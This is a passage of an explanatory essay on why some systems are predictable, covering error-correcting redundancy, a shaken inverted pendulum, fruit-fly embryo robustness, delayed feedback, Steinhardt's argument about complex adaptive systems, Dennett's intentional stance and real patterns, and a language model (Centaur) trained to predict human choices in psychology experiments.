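Suppose a computer stores a single bit, and there is a 1% chance that it flips before anyone reads it. To protect it, an engineer stores three copies and has the computer take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies flip. If each flips independently with probability p, then two particular copies flip while the third survives with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three copies flip with probability p³, so the total is

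3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.03%, or one error in roughly 3,400 readings instead of one in 100.

Storing three copies instead of one makes the memory's output easier to predict but its exact state harder to predict. The chance that every stored bit is unchanged falls from 99% with one copy to about 97% with three, while the chance of reading the right value rises from 99% to 99.97% because the memory takes a majority vote of the copies.

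A majority vote among three copies of a bit helps only if p, the chance that each copy is wrong, is below one half. At p = 0.6, the vote is wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single copy. The copies also need regular repair. If each has a 1% chance of flipping every day and nobody corrects them, the vote after a year is no better than a coin toss. If the computer takes a vote each night and rewrites all three copies to match, the bit still has about a 90% chance of being right a year later.

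The formula also assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a power surge that flips all three at once, the error rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%. Storing five copies would cut the error from independent flips to about 0.001%, but a surge would still flip all five. Once there are enough copies, most of the remaining error comes from shared causes like this, so a forecaster learns more by studying those causes than by counting copies.

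### A pendulum that stays upright

A one-metre pendulum balanced upside down on a still pivot soon falls. Any small tilt grows exponentially, so a tilt of a thousandth of a degree becomes a full degree in about 2.4 seconds. Predicting which way the pendulum will fall would require extremely precise measurements.

Shaking the pivot rapidly up and down can keep the pendulum upright. The approximate condition is

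(Aω)² > 2gℓ

where A is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of shakes per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ is the pendulum's length. Krondorfer, Kainz and colleagues (2025), in *Kapitza's Pendulum as a Classical Prelude to Floquet-Magnus Theory*, simulated a one-metre pendulum with A = 5 mm and ω = 1,000 per second, or about 159 shakes per second. The left side is 25 and the right side is 19.6, so the pendulum stays up. With A = 4 mm, the left side would be only 16 and it would fall.

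Seen from the moving pivot, the shaking pushes the weight alternately up and down. Upward pushes turn a tilted pendulum back towards the vertical, and downward pushes tip it further. The two would cancel if the tilt stayed constant, but the shaking also rocks the pendulum slightly, so its tilt is greatest when the push is upward. A push has more leverage at a larger tilt, so the upward pushes have the larger effect over a full cycle. If this difference is large enough to overcome gravity, the pendulum returns to the vertical.

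The shaking is the same whichever way the pendulum tilts, and no part of this apparatus measures the pendulum. Someone balancing a broom on their palm, by contrast, has to watch it and move their hand to correct each lean. Physicists use a similar effect in the Paul trap, which confines charged particles with rapidly oscillating electric fields.

The shaking makes the exact motion more complicated, because the forces now change throughout each six-millisecond cycle, but it makes the coarse forecast simple. In the simulated case, the pendulum sways around the vertical about once every 3.8 seconds, with a tiny, fast vibration added to the sway. Krondorfer and colleagues found that an equation for the slow sway alone closely followed the average of the full motion.

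That equation assumes small, fast shaking and small tilts. With larger and slower shaking, even a pendulum hanging downward can become unstable. *Dynamics of a system of coupled inverted pendula with vertical forcing* (2018) calculates the largest starting tilt from which a shaken pendulum stays up, and shows that this limit depends on the strength and frequency of the shaking. For the one-metre pendulum above, averaging the forces over a cycle gives a limit of about 38° if the pendulum starts from rest when the pivot is at its highest point.

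### Fly embryos in two temperatures

Individuals of a species develop to nearly the same result in their native environment, which biologists call *canalization*. An early fruit fly embryo is a single large cell containing many nuclei. A protein called Bicoid, most concentrated at the head end, helps switch on genes that divide the embryo into segments. One of the first visible signs of this division is seven stripes of another protein, Even-skipped.

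In *A Precise Bicoid Gradient Is Nonessential during Cycles 11–13 for Precise Patterning*, Lucchetta, Vincent and Ismagilov (2008) disturbed this process by running two streams of fluid past each embryo to hold the front half at 20 °C and the back half at 27 °C. Nuclei divide faster when warm, so those in the back half divided ahead of those in the front. Some nuclei moved by up to 40% of the egg's length, compared with much less than 10% in embryos at a single temperature, and the Bicoid pattern became highly abnormal. The seven stripes still formed precisely. By then, an extra round of division in the cool half had evened out the spacing of the nuclei.

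In *The Endo-siRNA Pathway Is Essential for Robust Development of the Drosophila Embryo*, Lucchetta, Carthew and Ismagilov (2009) investigated what makes this correction possible by studying mutants without Dicer-2, a protein that helps cells destroy selected RNA messages. At a uniform 20, 24 or 27 °C, the mutants formed normal stripes without the protein. The researchers then kept the front half of each embryo at 27 °C and the back half at 20 °C for the first 200 minutes. Embryos with working Dicer-2 still formed seven stripes and grew into larvae with the usual eight abdominal segments. The mutants formed only three to six stripes, and seven of the eight larvae had six segments or fewer. When the researchers put the Dicer-2 gene back, six of eight larvae developed normally.

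Even embryos with working Dicer-2 lost segments when the back half was at 17 °C instead of 20 °C. Mutants formed the right number of stripes when the front half was cooler, so in this experiment embryos needed the protection only when the back half was cooler. The groups were small, mostly three to eight animals, so the experiment is better evidence that Dicer-2 matters than of how much. The researchers suggest that Dicer-2 slows development in the warm half until the cool half catches up, but they did not show this directly.

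Other parts of the embryo's gene network also seem to reduce variation. *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm* attributes the effect to interactions between the genes that respond to Bicoid, and reports that variation increased in embryos with mutations in two of them. Researchers disagree about how much variation these genes have to remove. According to *Gene Expression Noise in Spatial Patterning*, a boundary set by one of them, *hunchback*, varies two to seven times less between embryos than the Bicoid level that should position it. Lucchetta, Vincent and Ismagilov cite measurements in which the two were equally precise. If those measurements are right, an undisturbed embryo has little variation to correct, and the temperature experiments are the stronger evidence that it can correct errors.

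### What the added parts protect

The controller, the spare copies and the embryo's RNA machinery each cancel disturbances to one quantity, while the shaking stops small tilts of the pendulum from growing. More parts alone wouldn't do this. A second heater that switched on and off at random would make the room's temperature vary more. Even when added parts do help, they make only the quantity they stabilise more predictable, and only within a working range.

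Biologists have found similar limits in evolved systems. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and complexity in biology, argues that organisms sometimes need new components to cope with new kinds of disturbance, and that these components can create new vulnerabilities. Natural selection can still favour such a component if the disturbances it handles are more frequent or more harmful than the ones it makes worse. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) tested the related idea that highly evolved networks resist some disturbances but are extremely sensitive to others. They analysed three models of cell division and report that the fragile mechanisms are targets of drugs in cancer trials.

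A record of stability can therefore mislead a forecaster. Over ten mild winters, the regulated room's temperature will stay within a degree of 20 °C, but the forecaster can't tell from that record how cold it must get outside before the heater reaches its maximum. The heater's fuel use would be a better warning, because it shows how much spare capacity remains.

### Late corrections and shared loads

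Feedback can create the variation that it normally removes if the correction arrives late. Suppose a controller checks a room every hour and makes a correction equal to the whole deviation it measures. With an up-to-date reading, it removes a 1 °C error within an hour. If each reading is an hour old, the deviations in successive hours are instead

1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, …

and the temperature swings up and down forever. By the time the controller responds to the warmth, the room has already cooled. Correcting by 1.5 times the measured deviation makes the swings grow by about 22% an hour. Correcting by only a quarter of it lets the room settle, although more slowly.

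According to Bechhoefer, this kind of instability arises when a disturbance travels around a feedback loop and returns at full strength but half a cycle late, so that the correction reinforces the error. His rule of thumb is to keep the gain at or below half the level at which the loop starts to oscillate. In some systems, oscillation begins abruptly at a critical gain and continues until the gain falls well below that level. To predict whether such a system will oscillate, a forecaster needs to know its history as well as its present settings.

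A steady oscillation is still easy to predict once its period is known. The rule "about 20 °C" no longer works for the room that swings every six hours, but the rule that its temperature repeats every six hours does. Delay reduces predictability more when the swings keep growing until another part of the system limits them, because the forecaster then has to know about that part too.

Parts that share a load can make failures larger. Suppose ten cables share a 100-tonne load equally, and each can bear 11 tonnes. If one snaps, the other nine must carry 11.1 tonnes each, so they snap too. If each cable has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that breaks it, there is a 9.6% chance that the whole load falls. If each cable held its own 10-tonne weight instead, the chance of losing something would still be 9.6%, but the loss would nearly always be a single weight. The average number of flawed cables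 is the same in both designs, but the amount that falls is far less predictable when the cables share the load.

Sharing the load also has a benefit if the cables are strong enough. If each could bear 12 tonnes, the remaining nine would hold after one snapped, and nothing would fall. A second break would put 12.5 tonnes on each of the remaining eight, and everything would fall. Sharing the load therefore prevents the small failures but leaves a rarer, larger one.

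### Systems that respond to being steered

People, firms and bacteria can change their behaviour in response to attempts to control them. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt builds a general argument on this in *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023). He defines a complex adaptive system as one with many interacting components that adapt to their environment and change together over time. Feedback loops between the components can make the system resist a change or respond disproportionately to it. It is also hard to trace the system's behaviour to individual components, so there may be no obvious place to intervene.

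Steinhardt argued that deep neural networks are systems of this kind, and that standard engineering methods are not enough to make them safe. Redundancy, for example, helps keep a machine working, but it also makes a system's behaviour harder to change. Closing one street, for instance, may only move its traffic to nearby streets.

In Steinhardt's first example, a city builds new highways to reduce congestion, but the extra capacity attracts new drivers and congestion ends up worse than before. The language model GPT-4, which he used as a collaborator, produced this example, and the essay gives no traffic data to support it. The mechanism also doesn't fully explain why congestion would get worse. If drivers come because journeys are faster, they should stop coming once journeys take as long as they used to. That would cancel the benefit of the new road, but congestion would get worse only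 if something else also happened, such as a bus service losing passengers to the road and then cutting its routes.

In Steinhardt's epidemic example, the *reproduction number* R is the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Steinhardt writes that during parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society seemed to have a "goal" of keeping R close to 1. People became less cautious when cases fell and more cautious when they rose, which made many policies surprisingly ineffective.

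In a simple model, each infected person would infect two others if everyone lived normally, and people reduce their contacts as cases rise. Cases stop growing once contacts have halved, because each infected person then infects one other on average (R = 1). If the government then introduces a mask rule that cuts transmission by 20%, R falls to 0.8 and cases decline, so people increase their contacts. Cases level off again when contacts reach 62.5% of normal, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.

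As with the heated room, the mask rule in the model barely changes the regulated quantity, here R, in the long run. But it lets people see each other more often and also leaves fewer cases, because people need less of a threat to maintain this milder caution. Anyone who looked only at R would miss these effects and conclude that the rule had failed.

In this example, people's response to case numbers makes the system both hard to control and predictable. A forecaster who knows about this response can expect R to return towards 1 after a new policy, without knowing who will meet whom. This tendency is a higher-level law in the same sense as the rule that a regulated room stays near 20 °C. It may still predict next week's R poorly. Case counts reflect earlier infections, so people respond late, and R may swing above and below 1.

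But an average R near 1 isn't strong evidence for this explanation. If an epidemic lasts 20 rounds of infection and ends with between a tenth and ten times as many new cases per round as it started with, R must have averaged between 0.89 and 1.12, whatever the cause. Growing immunity could also bring R down to 1. A better test, for which Steinhardt offers no data, would be whether R returned to 1 after policies pushed it away, and whether people's contacts changed at the same time.

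According to one published reply, the essay's thesis is partly circular, because people often call a system complex when it is hard to understand. Steinhardt's definition avoids this because it is based on interaction and adaptation, not difficulty. A stronger objection in the same reply is that most of his examples describe a single attempt at control. A government whose first policy fails can learn from the result and try another.

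Steinhardt counts a system as hard to control if it either resists intervention or responds to it unpredictably, but only an unpredictable response is a problem for a forecaster. In his example of a park that introduces a predator to control an invasive species, people may fail to foresee that the predator will eat native species too. With the epidemic, they may foresee the outcome and still be unable to change it easily.

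Ellis claims more broadly that higher levels of organisation are less predictable than lower ones. His evidence is that physics and chemistry have reliable laws, while psychology and sociology do not. That compares how successful different sciences have been, so it doesn't show that adding a level of organisation to a given system makes it less predictable. His own account of feedback control gives a reason to expect that adding feedback makes the regulated quantity more predictable.

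The epidemic's resistance to control also has limits. In the model above, a policy that cut transmission by more than half would keep R below 1 even if everyone returned to normal life and could relax no further, so the outbreak would die out. Steinhardt similarly recommends an antibiotic dose large enough to kill all the bacteria by a significant margin, because a low dose lets some survive and evolve resistance.

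## Why can beliefs and goals predict what physics cannot in practice?

The controller in a heated room keeps the temperature near 20 °C by responding to whatever pushes it away. People do something similar when they pursue a goal. The friend who promised a traveller a lift to the airport will take another road if one is closed. The traveller knows what her friend is trying to do, so she can predict that the car will arrive even if she doesn't know which roads will be open. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. "Intentional" here describes states of mind that are about something, as a belief can be about a flight, rather than things done on purpose.

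### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose someone playing against a chess computer wants to predict its next move. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three methods she could use. From the *physical stance*, she would measure the machine's physical state and trace the flow of energy through its circuits until it prints a move. This would work in principle, but the machine has far too many parts for anyone to do it.

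From the *design stance*, she would follow the instructions in the program, assuming that each component does its job. People predict when an alarm clock will ring in the same way. They look at the time it is set for and don't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

To predict a chess computer's move from the intentional stance, someone would ask which move is best, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has. In 1971, Dennett already thought that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way.

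| Stance | What the predictor works from | What can make the forecast fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The system's physical state and the laws of nature | Poor measurements or too little computing power |
| Design | What each part is for | A broken part |
| Intentional | Beliefs, goals and good reasoning | A broken part or a flaw in the design |

Each step down the table saves work by assuming more about the system. When an assumption fails, the predictor has to go back up a step or more. If a program always overlooks a certain trap, someone using the intentional stance will wrongly predict that it will avoid the trap, while someone who has read the code can predict the mistake. If a flood has soaked the computer, neither its goals nor its code will help predict what it does. The physical stance is easy to use in this case, because predicting that a waterlogged computer won't play doesn't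 require tracing every circuit.

Taking the intentional stance toward the chess computer, by assuming that it wants to win, gives the player predictions they did not already have. We could also say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to, but *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that this gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its "desire" to fit.

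### From beliefs and desires to a forecast

*True Believers* sets out the steps for predicting what a system will do from its beliefs and desires. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

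Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume that an agent knows every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The friend has heard the departure time and has driven to the airport before, so the traveller assumes that the friend knows when to leave and which way to go. The rule slightly overestimates what people know, because they forget things. It also requires a separate explanation for each false belief. For example, if someone wrongly told the friend that the flight had been delayed by an hour, the traveller should expect the car to be late.

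The predictor starts by assuming that the agent wants basic things such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and also wants whatever it believes will help it get them. Language allows much more specific predictions. A man can say that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy, which nobody could work out from his hunger. Dennett adds that saying what they will do gives people who keep their word a new reason to do exactly that. The friend's promise is therefore better evidence of what the friend will do than general goodwill is.

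These forecasts usually leave the details open. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. An observer using the intentional stance can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy or which words a politician will use in a speech, but may predict with confidence that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions.

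Leaving out these details makes it possible to link predictions. Dennett imagines a US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. The President would confer with the Cabinet and suspend him, officials would tell a news conference, journalists would write stories and editorials, and readers would write letters about them. Physics could not forecast that sequence in practice. The example is only a plausible story, though, and uncertainty builds up along such a chain. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 77% chance.

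### People who reason badly

People's mistakes seem to be a serious problem for a method that assumes rationality. The philosopher Stephen Stich raises this objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), first published in 1981. He describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. An ideally rational boy would do this only if he had a strange belief about the value of a quarter or wanted to cheat. Stich says most customers would simply assume the boy isn't very good at sums yet.

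In 1971, Dennett had claimed the opposite about what people do when a prediction of someone's behavior fails. He wrote that we first suspect the person lacked information or had other goals, and question their rationality only later. In extreme cases, we give up on the intentional stance and look for patterns in how the person responds, which is a kind of design stance.

Stich distinguishes two defences Dennett might offer. The "hard line" keeps the ideal of perfect rationality and treats errors as beyond what the intentional stance can describe. The "soft line" allows imperfect versions of the stance, each with particular limits on memory or reasoning. In later work that Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that people learn rules of thumb about one another's weaknesses, but he insists that these rules rest on an assumption of rationality.

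The soft line is clearly better for forecasting because many mistakes are regular. Suppose a child always forgets to carry when adding. Someone who assumes he adds perfectly will predict that he says 42 for 27 + 15, while someone who knows his habit will correctly predict 32. The correct prediction still relies on beliefs and desires, since it assumes that he understands the question and wants to answer it.

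Stich would drop the ideal altogether. On his account, we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, and we know that we forget things and miscalculate. We can therefore make sense of familiar errors, but when someone makes a bizarre one, we are unsure what they believe. If he is right, prediction from beliefs and goals should work less well on minds unlike the predictor's own, even highly rational ones. Experiments on how well people predict one another measure the size of these problems better than examples like the lemonade stand.

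### The Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection, which *True Believers* retells. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle. They could forecast the closing value of the Dow Jones index days ahead without thinking of anyone as a buyer or seller. If they can predict us without referring to our beliefs and desires, perhaps only less capable predictors need these concepts.

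Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They can predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market. Dennett compares the Martians to someone who hasn't understood an engine because he doesn't realise that different kinds of spark plug fit the same socket.

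This is a form of coarse-graining, with "an order for 500 shares" as the macrostate. The Martians lose no accuracy by ignoring the macrostate, because their calculation gives the right result for the order the broker actually places. They could also calculate what would have happened if he had used different words. But however many cases they calculated, they would have only a list of results, with no account of what the cases had in common. The strong form of the thesis, which is about accuracy, is therefore still false, but the example does support a claim about explanation. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, likewise says that such aliens would be missing something explanatory.

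Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many events along the route, including the car slowing at a junction and avoiding a collision. It can't see how the human got the answer without knowing about the junction.

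The human didn't need to know, because the husband was watching the road and would brake for any car he saw in time. His corrections removed most of the physical disturbances that the Martian had to calculate, but not all of them. If a lorry's brakes had failed and it had hit him from behind, the Martian would have predicted the accident, while the human would still have expected the guests to arrive for dinner.

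#### Does belief depend on who is watching?

One objection is that if a belief is whatever makes the intentional stance work, a person might have beliefs for us but not for the Martians. Dennett replies that predictors are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. The Martians could try the intentional stance on Mrs Gardner's husband and find that it works, even if they had no use for it.

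That answers the objection that whether we have beliefs could depend on how clever the Martians are, but two human observers might also disagree about what someone believes. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, imagines that Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Over the years they predict her behaviour about equally well, although they sometimes disagree on important matters, even on whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

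What Ella will do is still a matter of fact, so when the two interpreters make opposite predictions, one of them will be wrong. A third person could learn from both. If both have predicted Ella equally well so far, the third person should be less confident when they disagree, and might look for evidence about Ella's circumstances or health that neither interpretation includes.

### Many physical forms of the same thing

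Things of one higher-level kind can take many physical forms, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Jerry Fodor based a general account of the sciences on this fact, and his essay "Special Sciences" (1974) uses money as an example. People have paid each other with strings of shells, with banknotes and by signing cheques. Fodor accepted that each payment is a physical event to which physics applies. But a physical description of all possible payments would be an endless list of unrelated arrangements, and we have no reason to expect a law of physics about that list. Economics can have laws about payments because it groups these events by what they do.

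A forecaster who predicts from people's beliefs and goals can apply what she has learned to new cases. If she has found that people spend more after a pay rise, she can expect the same whether employers pay in cash or by bank transfer. Someone predicting from physics would have to start again when the form of payment changed.

Fodor's picture also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none. Suppose it is a law that a pay rise leads to more spending. Most physical arrangements that count as a pay rise develop into arrangements that count as more spending, but a few do not. In the terms used earlier for coarse-graining, summarising and evolving give the same answer for most microstates but not all. We can't tell from the economic description which cases will fail if the difference lies in physical details it leaves out.

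Jaegwon Kim identified a difficulty with this view in the early 1990s. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and tests on jadeite alone give no good reason to expect the same results from nephrite. Similarly, if beliefs take physically unrelated forms, their physical differences can't explain why a law that holds for one form would hold for the others. Something else must make the forms behave alike. Money, for example, takes different physical forms that work alike because people accept only what others will take from them.

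Wallace thinks that Fodor and others exaggerate the separation between the sciences. Biochemists study molecular bonds, and physicists have derived much of the theory of fluids from the behaviour of atoms. He grants that only fragments of such a derivation exist for thought. A complete derivation would explain why psychology's laws work, but forecasters can use those laws without one.

### Davidson on psychological laws

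Donald Davidson argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that psychology can never have laws as exact as those of physics. He began with three claims that seem to conflict:

- Mental events cause physical ones, as when a decision makes an arm move.
- Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law without exceptions or "other things being equal".
- No strict law connects mental events, described in mental terms, with physical events.

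Davidson reconciled them by concluding that each of these mental events is also a physical event. A strict law covers the decision and the arm's movement, but only when someone describes both in physical terms.

The third claim is the most important for prediction. Davidson based it on how people attribute beliefs. Suppose a friend says that the flight is at nine but sets off at ten. We might conclude that the friend misspoke, lost track of time or doesn't care about the flight, and we choose whichever makes the best sense of everything else the friend says and does. If there were a strict law that a certain brain state is always the belief "the flight is at nine", we could identify the friend's belief from the brain alone, however badly it fitted the rest of the friend's behaviour. Davidson thought that anyone who attributed beliefs from the brain alone would no longer be talking about belief.

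If Davidson is right, psychology can't make infallible forecasts. That is a small loss, because he accepted that psychology has rough generalisations, and forecasters in meteorology and geology rely on nothing stricter. His view also allows "she left early because she wanted to catch the flight" to identify a real cause, even though no strict psychological law connects wanting to catch flights with leaving early. Critics have questioned whether causation always requires a strict law.

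An ideal physical predictor can work out a macrostate from a microstate only if it knows which microstates belong to which macrostates. Davidson held that two people can't differ mentally without some physical difference, so the physical facts fix the mental ones. But by his argument, no strict law would let the Martians read the broker's beliefs from his particles. They would have to interpret the broker's behaviour, as we do.

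### What makes a pattern real?

People can see patterns where there are none, so Dennett needed a test for whether beliefs and desires describe a real pattern in behaviour. He took one from the mathematics of data compression. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, even if no one has found that description.

His first example is a picture of 900 dots, in which each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If random errors have changed nine of the dots, giving the rule and listing the exceptions is much shorter. The position of each exception takes ten bits, so all nine take 90.

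The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions in this way takes 2,250 bits, which is longer than the original list. The best possible code would still need about 730 bits, so the pattern passes the test but saves less than a fifth of the original length. Guessing each dot by the rule is still right 75% of the time, so a pattern can be useful for prediction even if it compresses the data very little.

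A more complicated rule may make fewer errors, so a forecaster has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the complexity. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, illustrates this choice with the string 0110111001101110, adding the digits needed to state a rule to the number of digits it gets wrong. Repeating "01" takes two digits and gets ten wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" takes eight and gets two wrong, for a total of 10. Copying the whole string takes 16. (Repeating "01101110", which he doesn't list, would take only eight and make no errors.) The calculation is simplified because it counts each error as one bit without recording where the error is. Dennett points out that the rule with the lowest total isn't always the best choice in practice. Someone with a quick, rough rule may win more money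 than a rival with a better rule, because she can place more bets.

#### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell on a grid is on or off, and has eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. Anyone who knows the starting state can predict every later state perfectly by applying this rule.

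Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps. With enough of these parts, an engineer could build a computer on the grid that could play chess. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a version that could also copy itself.

Predicting the chess machine's next move cell by cell would mean updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or about 10¹⁸ updates. Someone who knows which groups of cells stand for which chess moves can instead find a good move and predict that the machine will play it. This is much easier but less certain, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift into the machine and break it.

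#### Do higher-level models compress the data?

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse accepts that data contain a pattern if and only if they are compressible. But he argues that data scientists' practice makes it harder to treat a simple higher-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour. He concludes that this undermines the usual case for real patterns, and he proposes a revised research programme for their defenders.

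Dennett's own chess player shows why the problem matters. A complete record of the machine choosing one move would contain about 10¹⁸ bits, one for each cell at each step. The starting state takes about 10¹³ bits and, together with Conway's rule, determines the rest of the record. So the physical description compresses the record by a factor of about 100,000 without any reference to chess. Knowing that the machine will take a rook leaves nearly all of the cells unspecified.

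The chess description compresses the list of moves, which is a coarse-grained record of the whole game. Predicting the moves from it also takes far less computation, which is a separate advantage from compression. A defender of real patterns can rely on both advantages, but then has to explain why the list of moves is worth predicting. Someone playing against the machine wants to predict its moves because they have to respond to them.

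In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) goes further and argues that neither compression nor successful prediction can separate real patterns from false ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea. The Earth's rotation makes the surface about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, and uneven gravity makes it some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Each pattern counts as noise when oceanographers study the other, but both have real causes. McAllister concludes that all patterns are equally real, because any limit on how much noise to allow would be arbitrary.

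A forecaster can accept this conclusion and still prefer some patterns to others, because she already limits noise to the error she can tolerate. A formula that fits last year's lottery numbers will do no better than chance next year, whether or not we call it real. Dennett similarly remarks that people have become rich by selling astrology's patterns but never by betting on them.

### Why the strategy works

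None of this explains why people, animals and chess computers behave as if they had sensible beliefs and goals, when most collections of particles do not. Chess computers behave this way because programmers kept the versions that played well. For animals, Dennett appeals to natural selection. If explorers found unfamiliar creatures on another planet and had reason to think the creatures had evolved, they could expect them to respond suitably to common dangers and sources of food. The explorers could then start to predict the creatures' behaviour before knowing anything about their anatomy.

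Learning does the same within a single lifetime. A driver who keeps arriving late starts to leave earlier or finds a better route. In all these cases, a process has changed or removed the mechanisms that produced poor results. This answers Kim's question. Physically different mechanisms can follow the same higher-level law because selection, learning or a designer kept each of them for the same effect.

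Stich objects that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. Suppose 5% of a certain group of berries are poisonous, and eating a poisonous one does an animal 100 times as much harm as missing a meal. Eating a berry then does five times as much harm, on average, as avoiding it and missing a meal. An animal that treats every berry as poisonous is wrong 95% of the time, but it does better than one that eats them all. A forecaster who assumed that evolved animals have mostly true beliefs would wrongly expect it to eat the berries, while one who asked which behaviour had worked best in the past would correctly predict that it avoids them.

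Selection and learning therefore justify expecting a system to act effectively, sometimes by using shortcuts, in the kinds of situation that shaped it, but they don't justify assuming perfect rationality. We should be less confident when the system faces something new. Predictions from the intentional stance thus depend on conditions, just as we could predict the regulated room's temperature only while the heater had power to spare.

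Successful predictions from beliefs and goals also reveal little about the mechanism behind the behavior. Dennett predicts that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say 35. He expects the same of any Martians who could talk with us, so the prediction can't depend on how human brains do arithmetic. Fodor thought that the brain must contain sentence-like structures that correspond to beliefs. In 1981, Dennett expected some version of this idea to prove correct, but he denied that the success of the intentional stance showed it. By 1991, he was defending an alternative in which many small processes together produce the orderly pattern in behavior, though none of them has that pattern itself, and language makes beliefs look more precise than they are.

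Stich describes two robots that Dennett invented. Under any ordinary description of action, both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth works through the same internal steps as Mary, while Sally reaches the same results by a different method. The intentional stance gives the same forecasts for both robots. But Sally may respond more slowly than Mary and make different mistakes, so predicting Sally's errors requires studying her design.

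## How well does psychology predict people?

Predictions about people that don't use physics are much more reliable for some targets than for others. A traveller can be almost certain that her friend will drive her to the airport tomorrow, but a sociologist who knows thousands of facts about a nine-year-old can say very little about that child's school grades at fifteen. The claim that people are easy to predict at the level of psychology therefore has to be tested separately for everyday conduct, choices in a controlled task, the average effects of experiments, and the course of individual lives.

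### Appointments and red lights

A driver who crosses a junction on green risks her life on the prediction that drivers facing a red light will stop. She can make this prediction without knowing anything about them as individuals, because the danger of a crash, the threat of a fine and a rule that everyone has learned push careful and reckless people towards the same action. An appointment also makes behaviour easier to predict, because two people have already agreed on one of the many things they could do at three o'clock.

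Researchers have little reason to study everyday forecasts, such as that drivers will stop at a red light, because there is hardly any variation to explain when nearly everyone does the same thing. They concentrate on cases where the outcome is in doubt. Drivers also overlook how often these forecasts succeed, since they remember the one car that ran the light and forget the hundreds that stopped. People's confidence in everyday forecasts therefore comes more from common experience than from measurement.

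The usual measure of success in research on life outcomes also gives no credit for them. This measure, R², compares a forecaster's squared errors with the errors she would make by predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts / squared error of predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that always predict the average. Suppose 99 of every 100 patients keep their appointments. A receptionist who gives each patient a 99% chance of turning up will rarely be surprised, but her R² is zero because she can't tell which patient will miss an appointment. A low R² can mean that people are hard to predict, or that they behave so alike that there is little variation to predict.

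It is fair to say that on ordinary days the receptionist uses a record of past attendance and no psychology. Knowing people's beliefs and goals helps when the situation changes. For example, if an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the driver may edge over the line to let it pass, which you would not predict from a tally of past stops.

### Choices in the laboratory

Psychologists often design tasks in which people make different choices from one another. In a "two-armed bandit" task, for example, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines without knowing which pays better, and has to decide when to stop exploring. No rule or threat pushes everyone towards the same choice.

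In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built one model to predict choices across many such tasks. They transcribed 160 experiments into ordinary language, covering 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained an added set 0.15% as large. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the words that recorded human choices, not the instructions.

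Binz and colleagues trained a model, Centaur, on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far, and it assigned a probability to each possible answer. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, while specialised cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of task, scored 0.56. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

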